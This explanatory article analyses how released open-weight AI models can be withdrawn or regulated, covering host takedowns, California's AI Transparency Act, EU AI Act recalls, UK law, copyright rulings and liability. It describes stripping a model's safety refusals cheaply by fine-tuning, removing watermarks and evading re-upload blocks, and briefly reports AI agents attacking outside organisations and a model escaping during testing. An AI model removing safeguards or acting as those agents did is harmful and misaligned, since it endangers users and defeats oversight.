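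Hosts could also use hashes to block re-uploads, by refusing any file that matches a deleted one. This would stop exact copies, but a user could avoid the block by compressing the model or training it a little further. To catch these altered copies, a host would need the kind of similarity test that developers use to recognise their models in other companies' products, with the same risk of false alarms.

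Companies that need clear permission are the easiest users to deter. In July 2025 Stability announced a new use policy that banned sexually explicit images. Civitai, a model host, said it had to stop offering Stability's core models in its online image generator "in order to remain compliant" (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

Companies that host a model don't automatically remove it when its developer does. DeepInfra, an inference provider, still listed Stable Diffusion 1.5 a year after Runway deleted it. Microsoft's catalogue of models for business customers still included *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* in March 2026, months after Stability's own page had disappeared. If the licence doesn't change, a deletion gives providers little legal reason to stop offering the model. The licence for the early Stable Diffusion models grants an irrevocable right to distribute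 them, so Runway's deletion didn't make other people's copies unlawful.

### Large and small models

A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 uploaded by ybelkada, in *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, takes up 5.48 gigabytes. It would download in about seven minutes on a home connection of 100 megabits per second, fit on a cheap memory stick and run on an ordinary gaming computer. Thousands of people could easily keep copies of such a model, and any of them could upload it again if every host deleted it.

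The largest WizardLM-2 model was much harder to save. It had about 141 billion weights, or 282 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which would take more than six hours to download on the same connection. Microsoft withdrew it within hours, so many people downloading it at home may not have finished. But only one person with a faster connection had to finish for the model to remain available. Ethanc8 asked anyone who still had the team's other models and "sufficient bandwidth and time" to upload them.

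Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes and would take about a day and a half to download at that speed. It would fit on a two-terabyte external drive, so a determined hobbyist could keep a copy, but few people could run it without an inference provider. If Moonshot withdrew K3 and the main inference providers agreed to drop it, most people would lose access even though many copies survived. A takedown could therefore reduce the use of a very large model far more than that of a small one. This difference shrinks as hardware gets cheaper and volunteers compress the weights.

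### When only the hosted version disappears

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models, ended access through that site but did not change access to the published weights. In late October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had generated false accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed the model within hours, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*.

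Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, and that it removed the model from AI Studio "to prevent this confusion". It kept Gemma available to developers through its API. VentureBeat reported that Google didn't say whether users could recover projects they had built with Gemma in AI Studio. Users in a later thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemma 3 API not working*, found that Gemma 3 had also stopped working through the API, while Gemma 4 still worked.

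Google could end both kinds of access immediately because it controlled the servers. A copy of Gemma already on someone's laptop would have kept working. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 270 million weights, which take up about half a gigabyte at 16 bits each, and can run on a phone.

Blackburn's office repeated to VentureBeat her view that AI companies should shut their models down "until you can control it". Google could shut down the copies of Gemma it ran itself, but not the copies others had downloaded.

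## Can governments and courts overrule the developer and the host?

Senator Blackburn had no power to make Google withdraw Gemma from AI Studio, and Google chose to do it. But governments and courts can issue orders that a company must legally follow. Some orders bind only the developer, while others bind hosts, businesses that use a model, or individuals who have a copy on their home computer. Orders also differ in whether they apply to copies that people have already downloaded.

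| Power | Whom it binds | Existing copies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's rule for licensees | Developers, and licensees that receive a notice | Covered once the licensee has the notice | In force since September 30, 2026 |
| California's rule for hosts | Websites and apps that offer weights for download | Not covered | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU power over general-purpose models | The model's provider, usually its developer | Covered only if the provider can reach them | Available since August 2, 2026 |
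| UK offence on generators of child abuse images | Anyone who adapts, possesses or supplies one | Covered | Became law in April 2026 |
| Copyright judgment | The losing party, and indirectly others who hold copies | Depends on the country and the use | Trial rulings in London and Munich |

### California's rule for licensees

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of image, video and audio generators to mark what their systems produce. People can't see the mark, which the Act calls a latent disclosure, but software can read it. It contains the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) lists deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation among the harms that motivated the Act. The rule doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't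 affect Alder's nursing model, but it does affect image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

Someone who has a model's weights can disable the marking. The original 2024 law tried to prevent this through the licence. According to Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, a developer had to require its licensees by contract to keep the marking capability. If the developer knew that a licensee had disabled the capability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. A second law, AB 853, delayed the start of the duty from January 1 to August 2, 2026, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

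A developer that has used an irrevocable licence such as Apache 2.0 can't easily obey an order to revoke it. In June 2026, while legislators were rewriting the Act through the bill SB 1000, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked them to drop the revocation requirement. The coalition argued that the Act already applied directly to people who modify and deploy AI systems. It wanted developers to be able to comply by describing good practice in their documentation.

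In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) rejected this argument on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, the non-profit that sued Vizio. Kühn pointed out that the MIT licence lets people add their own terms when they pass software on, so a developer could add a right to terminate. The GPL already covers conflicts with outside law by requiring anyone who can't obey both to stop distributing the software. Kühn also complained that GitHub hadn't named one model whose release the Act had prevented.

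Kühn is right about new releases, although a developer that added such a term would no longer be offering the standard MIT licence. The argument doesn't apply to models that are already public. Black Forest Labs released the image generator FLUX.1 schnell under Apache 2.0 in 2024 and can't add a termination right to the copies people downloaded then.

SB 1000 became law on September 30, 2026, and took effect at once. The duty to revoke had lasted less than two months. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, sets out a different procedure:

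1. When a developer licenses its system, it must tell the licensee about the Act's requirements.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice.
3. A licensee that gets the notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and offering it to others. This includes copies and modified versions. The licensee must also report back to the developer.
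4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

Suppose Alder also makes an image generator, and Birch removes the marking from its copy. Alder finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday, so it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to act. If it sends a notice at the deadline, Birch has until 9 a.m. the following Monday to restore the marking or stop using the model.

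Alder can obey the Act without revoking an irrevocable licence, because it can choose to send a notice. The coalition therefore got most of what it wanted. The new procedure also puts more pressure on Birch than the old one did. Birch's duty to stop now comes from a statute, so it can't answer that weights have no copyright or that federal law overrides Alder's contract.

A notice may work better than ending the licence. The 96-hour deadline applies to a licensee "that receives a notice", and the Act has no matching duty for a licensee whose permission the developer has terminated. If Alder terminated Birch's permission, it would have to rely on the licence, which a court might not enforce, to make Birch stop.

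The Act is weak on detection because it expressly relieves developers of any duty to monitor or investigate their licensees. A developer has to act only when it knows who the licensee is. If Birch used its altered copy inside its own office and told nobody, Alder would probably never have to send a notice.

Cedar, which got its file from a mirror without a licence, might not be a licensee at all. But if Cedar publishes a modified generator, the Act may apply to Cedar directly. Before SB 1000, the Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that it now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California.

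*SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post from August 2026, describes someone who uploads a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion that a person in Sacramento can download. The uploader would have to make the system mark its images and offer the public a free tool for checking them. A hobbyist can link to somebody else's tool, as long as it can read the marks.

A violation costs $5,000, and only the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. For developers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a month of inaction could cost $150,000, but the daily rule doesn't mention licensees. SB 1000 deleted a clause that let public lawyers seek an injunction against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its licence. A city attorney who wanted a court to order Birch to stop might now have to rely on another law.

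### California's rule for hosts

From January 1, 2027, AB 853 forbids a host to "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures. It defines a host as a website or app that offers source code or model weights for download, whether or not it charges for them. The definition has no minimum size. Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub would seem to qualify, and so would a university that keeps an archive of old models.

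SB 1000 did not change this sentence but greatly increased its effect. Previously, a host only had to consider systems from developers with more than a million users, perhaps a dozen companies by the August blog post's estimate. Now that anyone can be a covered developer, a host has to consider every image, video and audio generator on its site.

A host is liable only for what it knows. Hugging Face can't know how each of its 3 million models behaves, but a complaint could alert it to a problem with one of them. If Alder reported a version of its image generator with the marking removed, and staff confirmed it, Hugging Face would have a legal reason to take it down. Neither Alder nor anyone else who reported it would need to own a copyright. This gives developers a better argument than before for getting a derivative removed, but only when the marking is missing.

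Hosts may remove more than the law requires. The blog post predicts that their lawyers won't assess models one by one, and will prefer to filter automatically, block Californian visitors or require uploaders to vouch for their files. That seems likely for small hosts, because terms like Hugging Face's leave a host with very little to lose if it wrongly deletes a model, but it could be penalized for keeping one it should have removed.

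Nobody yet knows how an open-weight model can comply. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but the developer must meet the requirements only as far as is technically feasible. According to the blog post, a user with the weights could cut out the marking step in an afternoon or train it away. The post gives two possible readings of the law, either that the feasibility wording exempts open-weight models altogether or that publishing one is illegal in California.

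A court would have good reasons to reject the second reading. The Act has rules for websites that offer weights and for licensees that modify a system, and these would make little sense if nobody could lawfully publish weights. Under a reading between the two, a developer must include the best mark it can, and a host must refuse versions that have none. Hosts would then have to refuse the copy that Birch stripped, but Alder could keep publishing the original.

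Many of Civitai's files are LoRAs, which can't generate an image on their own. A host could therefore argue that a LoRA isn't a "system" and doesn't need to place any disclosures.

The hosting rule doesn't require anyone to retrieve or delete copies users have already downloaded. It also does nothing about file-sharing over BitTorrent.

### The European Union's power to recall a model

The European Union has a stronger power on paper. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to bring it into line with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as Llama, Qwen or GPT-6.2 Astra. The provider is normally the developer, although someone who modifies the model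 can sometimes become one.

The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

A provider that ignores what the article calls a "request" risks a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

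Under the AI Act, withdrawing an AI system stops further supply, while recalling it aims to get it back from those who have it, take it out of service or disable it. These definitions cover AI systems, which are finished products, but the terms presumably have similar meanings where the Act uses them for models.

OpenAI could withdraw or recall a closed model by switching it off for European customers. For an open-weight model, the two orders would have very different results. If the Commission asked Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3, Moonshot could delete its official page, stop selling access in Europe and use its agreements with the larger inference providers to make them stop too. If the Commission asked for a recall, Moonshot could publicly ask users to delete the model, but it couldn't disable a copy on a hospital's server in Lyon.

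Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission would need another law to order the hospital to delete its copy or Hugging Face to remove a stranger's upload. It would also struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no office or customers in Europe.

The Commission has been able to use the power since August 2, 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks had to answer extra questions.

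Asked by a journalist on September 11 about incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside organisations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

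By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also reports that the investigation raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission then asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. In late November the Commission had still not gone beyond asking questions.

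The incidents involved models that run on their developers' own servers. Recalling one of these models would show that the Commission is willing to use the power, but it would not test the hard case of a model with thousands of independent copies.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the three campaign groups, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The open letter also objects that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

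Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit depictions of people who have not consented, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities enforce the ban for most systems, but the AI Office enforces it when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model.

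A ban on systems suits open-weight models better than a recall because it applies to the product built on the model. A company in Madrid that sells an app for undressing people in photographs can't defend itself by saying it downloaded the model lawfully. But the AI Act largely excludes individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so each country's criminal law determines whether a person can be punished for making such pictures at home.

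### The British offence of possessing a generator

The United Kingdom has made it a crime to possess certain models. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says it will be illegal to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image generator", a tool for producing images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act's definition covers programs, services and information in electronic form, so it can include a file of model weights.

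The offence covers tools made or adapted to produce abuse images. It therefore shouldn't apply to an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which nobody built for that purpose, even though researchers found abuse images in its training dataset. It clearly covers a LoRA trained on abuse images, so a person in Britain who downloaded one from Civitai before the site removed it would now have reason to fear keeping it.

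This power applies more directly to private copies than any other in this section. Possessing a copy is the offence, so prosecutors don't have to show that the owner accepted a licence, got the file from a particular host or used it to make a picture. A derivative made at home is as illegal as one from a website.

The Act has a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A police analyst could keep a seized model to recognise its output. An independent researcher could perhaps do the same, but the defendant has to prove the purpose, so a careful university would get legal advice or work with the police before handling such a file.

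The bill became law on April 29, 2026. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gave June 29 as the date the law would take effect, though parts of a large British act often start on different days.

A criminal law can't delete files either, and police usually have to search someone's computer to learn what is on it. But the threat of prison may persuade many people to delete a model they would have kept if they risked only breaching Stability AI's licence. It also gives hosts and uploaders a much stronger reason to keep such models offline.

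### American controls on exports, imports and purchases

When the United States has tried to control model weights, it has generally exempted those already public. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that would have required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. It didn't cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

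The exemption followed from how export controls work. They apply when something leaves the country, and a model on a public website can reach every country within minutes of its release. The brief ban on overseas access to Fable 5 could work only because that model was closed.

A government can also try to stop people from importing foreign models. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek-R1 became popular, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Congress hadn't passed it by the end of that year. An import ban could stop American companies from openly adopting the next Qwen model. It would be much harder to enforce against a student, who could download a renamed copy. It also wouldn't by itself make anyone delete the Qwen models they already had.

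Such a ban could also fail in court. Peter Harrell's argument about exempt transfers of information applies to presidential sanctions, and Congress could avoid it by passing a new law, but that law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Someone who publishes weights could argue the same, but the comparison is imperfect because people can't read 30 billion weights the way they read source code.

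Purchasing rules avoid most of these problems. In February 2025 New York's governor banned DeepSeek's app from the state government's devices. As an employer or customer, a government can decide what its own staff run and require the same of its contractors. It can order them to remove existing copies, check that they have done so and end a contract if they refuse. But private companies with no government business can ignore the rule.

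### Do weights contain copies of other people's work?

Authors, musicians and photographers may have a legal claim on a model even if its developer has no copyright in the weights. A songwriter, for example, could argue that Alder's weights contain a copy of their song. If a court agreed, anyone who copied the model would also be copying the song, and a licence from Alder would not make that lawful.

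The High Court in London rejected a claim of this kind in Getty Images v. Stability AI in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability of training Stable Diffusion on its pictures. It dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it couldn't show that any of the training had happened in Britain. It was left with the unusual argument that the finished model was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids people to import or distribute in some circumstances.

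Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an infringing copy doesn't have to be a physical object, so a file of weights could qualify. But she held that it must contain a copy of the work, or have once contained one. Training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored the photographs. Getty had argued that it was enough if making the model would have infringed copyright in Britain. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with Getty's watermark.

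A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled the other way in GEMA v. OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI's models repeated large parts of them in answer to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that their weights therefore contained reproductions. The lyrics existed only as numerical values spread across the network, but the court still counted them as reproductions because a user could get them back out.

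OpenAI relied on an exception in European law that lets people copy works to analyse text and data. The court held that the exception covers copies made to prepare and carry out the analysis, but not the lasting storage of whole lyrics in a model. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular songs nearly word for word, while the claim before the London court didn't depend on any photograph being stored in the weights. A British judge could follow the Getty ruling and still find an infringing copy in a model that had memorised a picture. The GEMA ruling would likewise let a German judge find no copy in a model that had learned only a general style. On this reading, a court has to determine which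 works a model can reproduce, and the answer may differ between two versions of the same family.

This could also create trouble for people who modify models. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a few hundred songs may cause it to memorise them, even if the original contained no copies of them. A derivative may also lose what its parent had memorised.

### What an order against a released model could achieve

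GEMA sued OpenAI over a closed service. OpenAI can block the nine lyrics with a filter, retrain the model or stop offering it in Germany, and the change applies to every user at once. The Munich court's other GEMA case, decided in July 2026, was against Suno, which generates songs on its own servers, so it has the same options. Neither case required the court to decide what to do about thousands of independent copies of a model.

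Getty's appeal could raise that problem, because Stability published the weights of Stable Diffusion. A judge could order Stability to pay damages and to stop distributing the model. The order to stop would change little now, because the official pages for versions 1.5, 2 and 2.1 are already gone.

A win for Getty could matter more to companies that use the model. Under British copyright law, a business can infringe by importing an infringing copy, keeping one for its work or selling one, if it knows or has reason to believe that the copy infringes. A London design studio with Stable Diffusion on its server has no reason to believe that today. After a well-publicised judgment for Getty, the studio would find it hard to claim it didn't know, and Getty could ask a court to make it hand over or destroy its copy. These rules mostly wouldn't apply to a person who used the same file at home for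 fun.

German law also lets a rights holder demand that an infringer destroy unlawful copies and recall those it has distributed. If GEMA proved that an open-weight model contained its members' lyrics, it could make these demands of the developer and of German companies that ran the model. The developer would have the same trouble recalling copies as it would under the EU's AI Act. GEMA would have to find the companies and sue each one that resisted, because a judgment binds only the parties to the case.

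Hosts would probably respond faster than users. GitHub acted on Meta's notice about LLaMA even though no court had recognised a copyright in the weights. A songwriter with a court judgment would have a far stronger claim, and could send notices with the judgment attached to every large host in a day. The developer could then publish a new version without the lyrics. Most businesses would have good reason to switch to it, but copies of the old version would remain on BitTorrent and private drives.

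## Who answers for harm done with a modified model?

A court can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but that doesn't compensate anyone the model has already harmed. Suppose a hobbyist takes Alder's 30-billion-weight model and trains it to stop refusing requests. The original referred people who asked about drug doses to a doctor, but the new version gives them a specific dose. The hobbyist uploads it to a host, and the start-up Cedar builds its symptom checker on it. One of Cedar's customers follows the app's advice, takes too much of a painkiller and damages her liver.

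### What each party could have prevented

Cedar had the best chance to prevent the injury. It knew that people would ask about doses, so it could have tested those questions, paid a pharmacist to check the answers or used Alder's original model. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, warns that when a business runs an open model itself, it becomes responsible for monitoring and safeguards. The guide also recommends checking a model's history, especially if someone has modified it.

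The hobbyist could have left the refusals in place, or at least warned people on the model's page. The host could have removed the model after a complaint, but was unlikely to find the problem on its own among millions of files.

Alder could have made the refusals harder to remove, but not by much. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences against this kind of tampering last only several hundred steps of training when outside teams attack them. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better for whole scientific fields, but a model that had never read about drugs would be useless to nurses. Alder could also have removed the refusals itself before release to see how the model behaved. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test.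 If the result had been bad, Alder's only sure precaution would have been to keep the weights private.

All four will point to their terms. Alder's licence disclaims every warranty, and the host's terms cap what it owes its users. But the injured customer accepted only Cedar's terms, so the other parties' terms mostly don't bind her. Those terms matter more if Cedar pays her and then wants Alder to share the cost. Reed Smith, another law firm, points out that sellers of closed models often agree to cover customers against copyright claims, typically if the customers keep the built-in filters on, while open-weight licences usually disclaim everything. Cooley adds that companies running open models may also lack such protection when an output is harmful or inaccurate.

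| Party | What it could have done | What it disclaims | The customer's likely claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Test a stripped version, or keep the weights private | All warranties | Weak if the original refused to give doses |
| Hobbyist | Leave the refusals in, or warn people | Whatever the attached licence disclaims | Possible in the United States, but the hobbyist may be anonymous or poor |
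| Host | Remove the model after a complaint | Nearly everything | Difficult unless it ignored a specific warning or ran the model itself |
| Cedar | Test the app, add a filter or use the original | As much as its terms and the law allow | Strongest |

### Who is a provider under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets authorities fine them, but injured people have to claim compensation for costs such as medical bills under other laws.

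Most duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the European market under their own name, even for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads an open model to someone else's repository is still the provider, and the repository's owner isn't. Alder would have a provider's duties even without an office in Europe.

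A foreign developer can avoid those duties if it clearly bars others from selling the model, or products built on it, in Europe. Anyone who then sells such a product there becomes the model's provider. Meta's terms for Llama 4 may not meet this condition, because they let Europeans use finished products built on the model, such as a Texas company's chatbot.

Cedar provides the finished app, which is an AI system and is subject to its own rules. A symptom checker that counts as a medical device may be "high-risk". Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for safety components in regulated products until August 2, 2028. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a company that presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses is treated as intending them. A use policy is evidence of what the company intended, so it can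 help the company even if the company never enforces it.

### The one-third threshold

A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger that the most advanced models pose to society). As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

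The hobbyist is nowhere near the line. The Commission estimates training compute for ordinary language models with the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in training. If Alder used 15 trillion tokens, it spent about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier of the same model would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of that. The hobbyist might need 10 million, which is 500,000 times fewer.

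Cursor's Composer 2, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, probably crosses the threshold of one-third of the base model's computing. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base accounted for a quarter of the total computing. If so, Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, which is nine times the threshold. In general, a modifier crosses the threshold whenever the base accounts for less than three-quarters of the total.

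The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Robinson's figure is roughly right.** VentureBeat and eWeek report it as a share of all computing, but The Decoder reports it as a share of pretraining, the long first stage of training. On The Decoder's version, Cursor's additional pretraining alone would be three times Moonshot's, so the result is the same.
- **Enough of Cursor's computing counts.** For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to changing the weights. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and learns from its scores. Cursor could argue that generating the attempts doesn't count. To get below the threshold, it would have to exclude more than eight-ninths of its computing.
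- **Composer 2 is a general-purpose model.** Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger said that it can't write poems or help with taxes. But it does answer questions and write plans, and a text model trained with more than 10²³ operations normally counts as general-purpose.
- **Cursor offers it in Europe under its own name.** Putting a model into an app that Europeans can use is enough.

If these hold, Cursor has to document its own changes but not Moonshot's work. It also has to adopt a copyright policy, summarise its training data and appoint a representative in the EU. Its next model, Composer 2.5, would be further over the threshold. According to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), Cursor's own training took 85% of that model's computing, which is 17 times the threshold.

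Composer 2 may also have systemic risk in the Act's sense. The Act presumes this above 10²⁵ training operations, and the Commission counts the base model's training toward that total. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. If the formula is applied to those 32 billion, Composer 2 would pass 10²⁵ with a K2.5 trained on more than about 13 trillion tokens. That's plausible, since one much smaller model among the Commission's examples was trained on 36 trillion. K2.5 alone would need about 52 trillion to pass. Cursor could therefore have to assess and reduce systemic risks even if Moonshot didn't.

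The threshold is a poor measure of danger, because a coding assistant crosses it and a model whose refusals were removed for the price of a meal does not. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and expects more to do so in future. Its *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission could still argue that a small change had transformed a model's systemic risk, but it has told modifiers to expect duties only in exceptional cases.

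Training compute is also becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act, and that developers now rely heavily on other methods, including distillation. When a developer distills a larger model into a smaller one, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model toward the smaller one's total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that such techniques could let developers improve their models while staying under a legal limit.

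### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and foreign providers don't need a European representative. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

A restrictive licence can stop a model from counting as open source. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes bans on commercial use, which rule out MiniMax M2.7, and requirements for an extra licence above a certain number of users, which rule out Llama 4. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify either, because larger companies need an agreement to sell access to it. Kimi K2.5 is more likely to qualify, since its licence only requires very successful products to display its name, and the Commission allows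 terms that ensure credit.

Safety terms get more leeway. A licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly single anyone out. Alder's ban on all medical advice might be too broad, but a ban on prescribing doses without a clinician would be more likely to be allowed.

A developer can also lose the exemption by gating its model. The Commission accepts identity checks for security, but it treats collecting personal data for other reasons as a form of payment. If Alder collected email addresses for advertising, its model would no longer count as free.

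The Open Source Initiative has an interest in keeping the category of open-source AI narrow. Its 2025 letter to the European Commission, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, raised the problem of companies using the label wrongly. The organization also opposed parts of the EU's draft code of practice that open-source projects couldn't have followed. According to its *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a later draft made use policies optional and exempted open-source AI from having to prohibit certain uses.

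### Europe's new product liability law

The injured customer's best European claim may come from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member countries to adopt it, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A 1985 law still covers earlier products, but a substantial software update after the deadline can bring an old app under the new rules.

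The new law expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and online services, but not information or "the mere source code of software". Alder might argue that a weights file is more like source code, because it does nothing until a program runs it. Cedar might argue that its app only gave out information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that containing a harmful health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. That ruling probably wouldn't protect Cedar, because Cedar sold software that produced the dose, and the new law covers AI systems.

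Cedar is the app's manufacturer. The customer can also claim against the maker of a defective component, so Alder is a possible defendant. Someone who substantially changes a product can be liable as the manufacturer of the changed product. Where product safety law sets no other test, a change is substantial if it alters the product's intended functions, compliance with safety rules or risk profile. Removing a model's refusals seems to qualify, although it takes a tiny fraction of the computing that would make someone a provider under the AI Act.

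Alder would say that the model was safe when Alder released it. The customer could reply that a safeguard anyone can remove in minutes was defective from the start. Alder has the better argument here, because the original model refused to give the kind of dangerous doses that hurt her. Its argument would be much weaker if the original had given them too.

The hobbyist probably isn't liable under the Directive, which excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the injured person can claim from that company but not from the volunteer who developed it. Charging nothing doesn't guarantee Alder the same protection. A product given away as part of a business can still be commercial, so a court might look at whether Alder released the model to attract paying customers. Asking for personal data in return can also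 make the supply commercial, unless Alder uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The Directive makes the customer's case easier to prove. She has to show a defect, an injury and a link between them, but a court can order Cedar to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or the link, was likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. Cedar can't avoid liability through a warning or a clause in its terms.

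The Directive would be less help to a woman whose face someone put into a sexual image. It covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not an invasion of privacy by itself. She would have to rely on another law unless the image had made her ill.

A host that only passes files along keeps the protection that EU law gives to online intermediaries. It can lose that protection if it presents a product as its own and fails to name a responsible company in the EU. A host that sells access to a model running on its own servers would also find it harder to argue that it is an intermediary.

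### Negligence and product liability in the United States

If the customer lives in California, she has two main options. One is to sue for negligence, which requires her to show that a company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her injury. Her case against Cedar looks good. Alder would argue that the hobbyist and Cedar made their own choices after the release. American courts sometimes excuse an earlier party when nobody could have foreseen what a later one did. But Alder would struggle to call this unforeseeable, because Hugging Face hosts thousands of stripped models. She would find it harder to say what Alder should have done differently, short of keeping the weights private.

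Under product liability law, a commercial seller can be liable without proof of carelessness. But when the complaint is about a product's design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which raises the same difficulty again. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim over a chatbot app to proceed to the extent that it concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed claims against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The companies later agreed to settle, so the case set no precedent on appeal.

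Under the usual American rule, the maker of a sound component isn't liable for the finished product unless it substantially helped build the component into that product. Alder had never heard of Cedar, but a developer that helped a partner adapt its model would be more exposed to liability. The host would probably rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post, though its application to model weights is untested.

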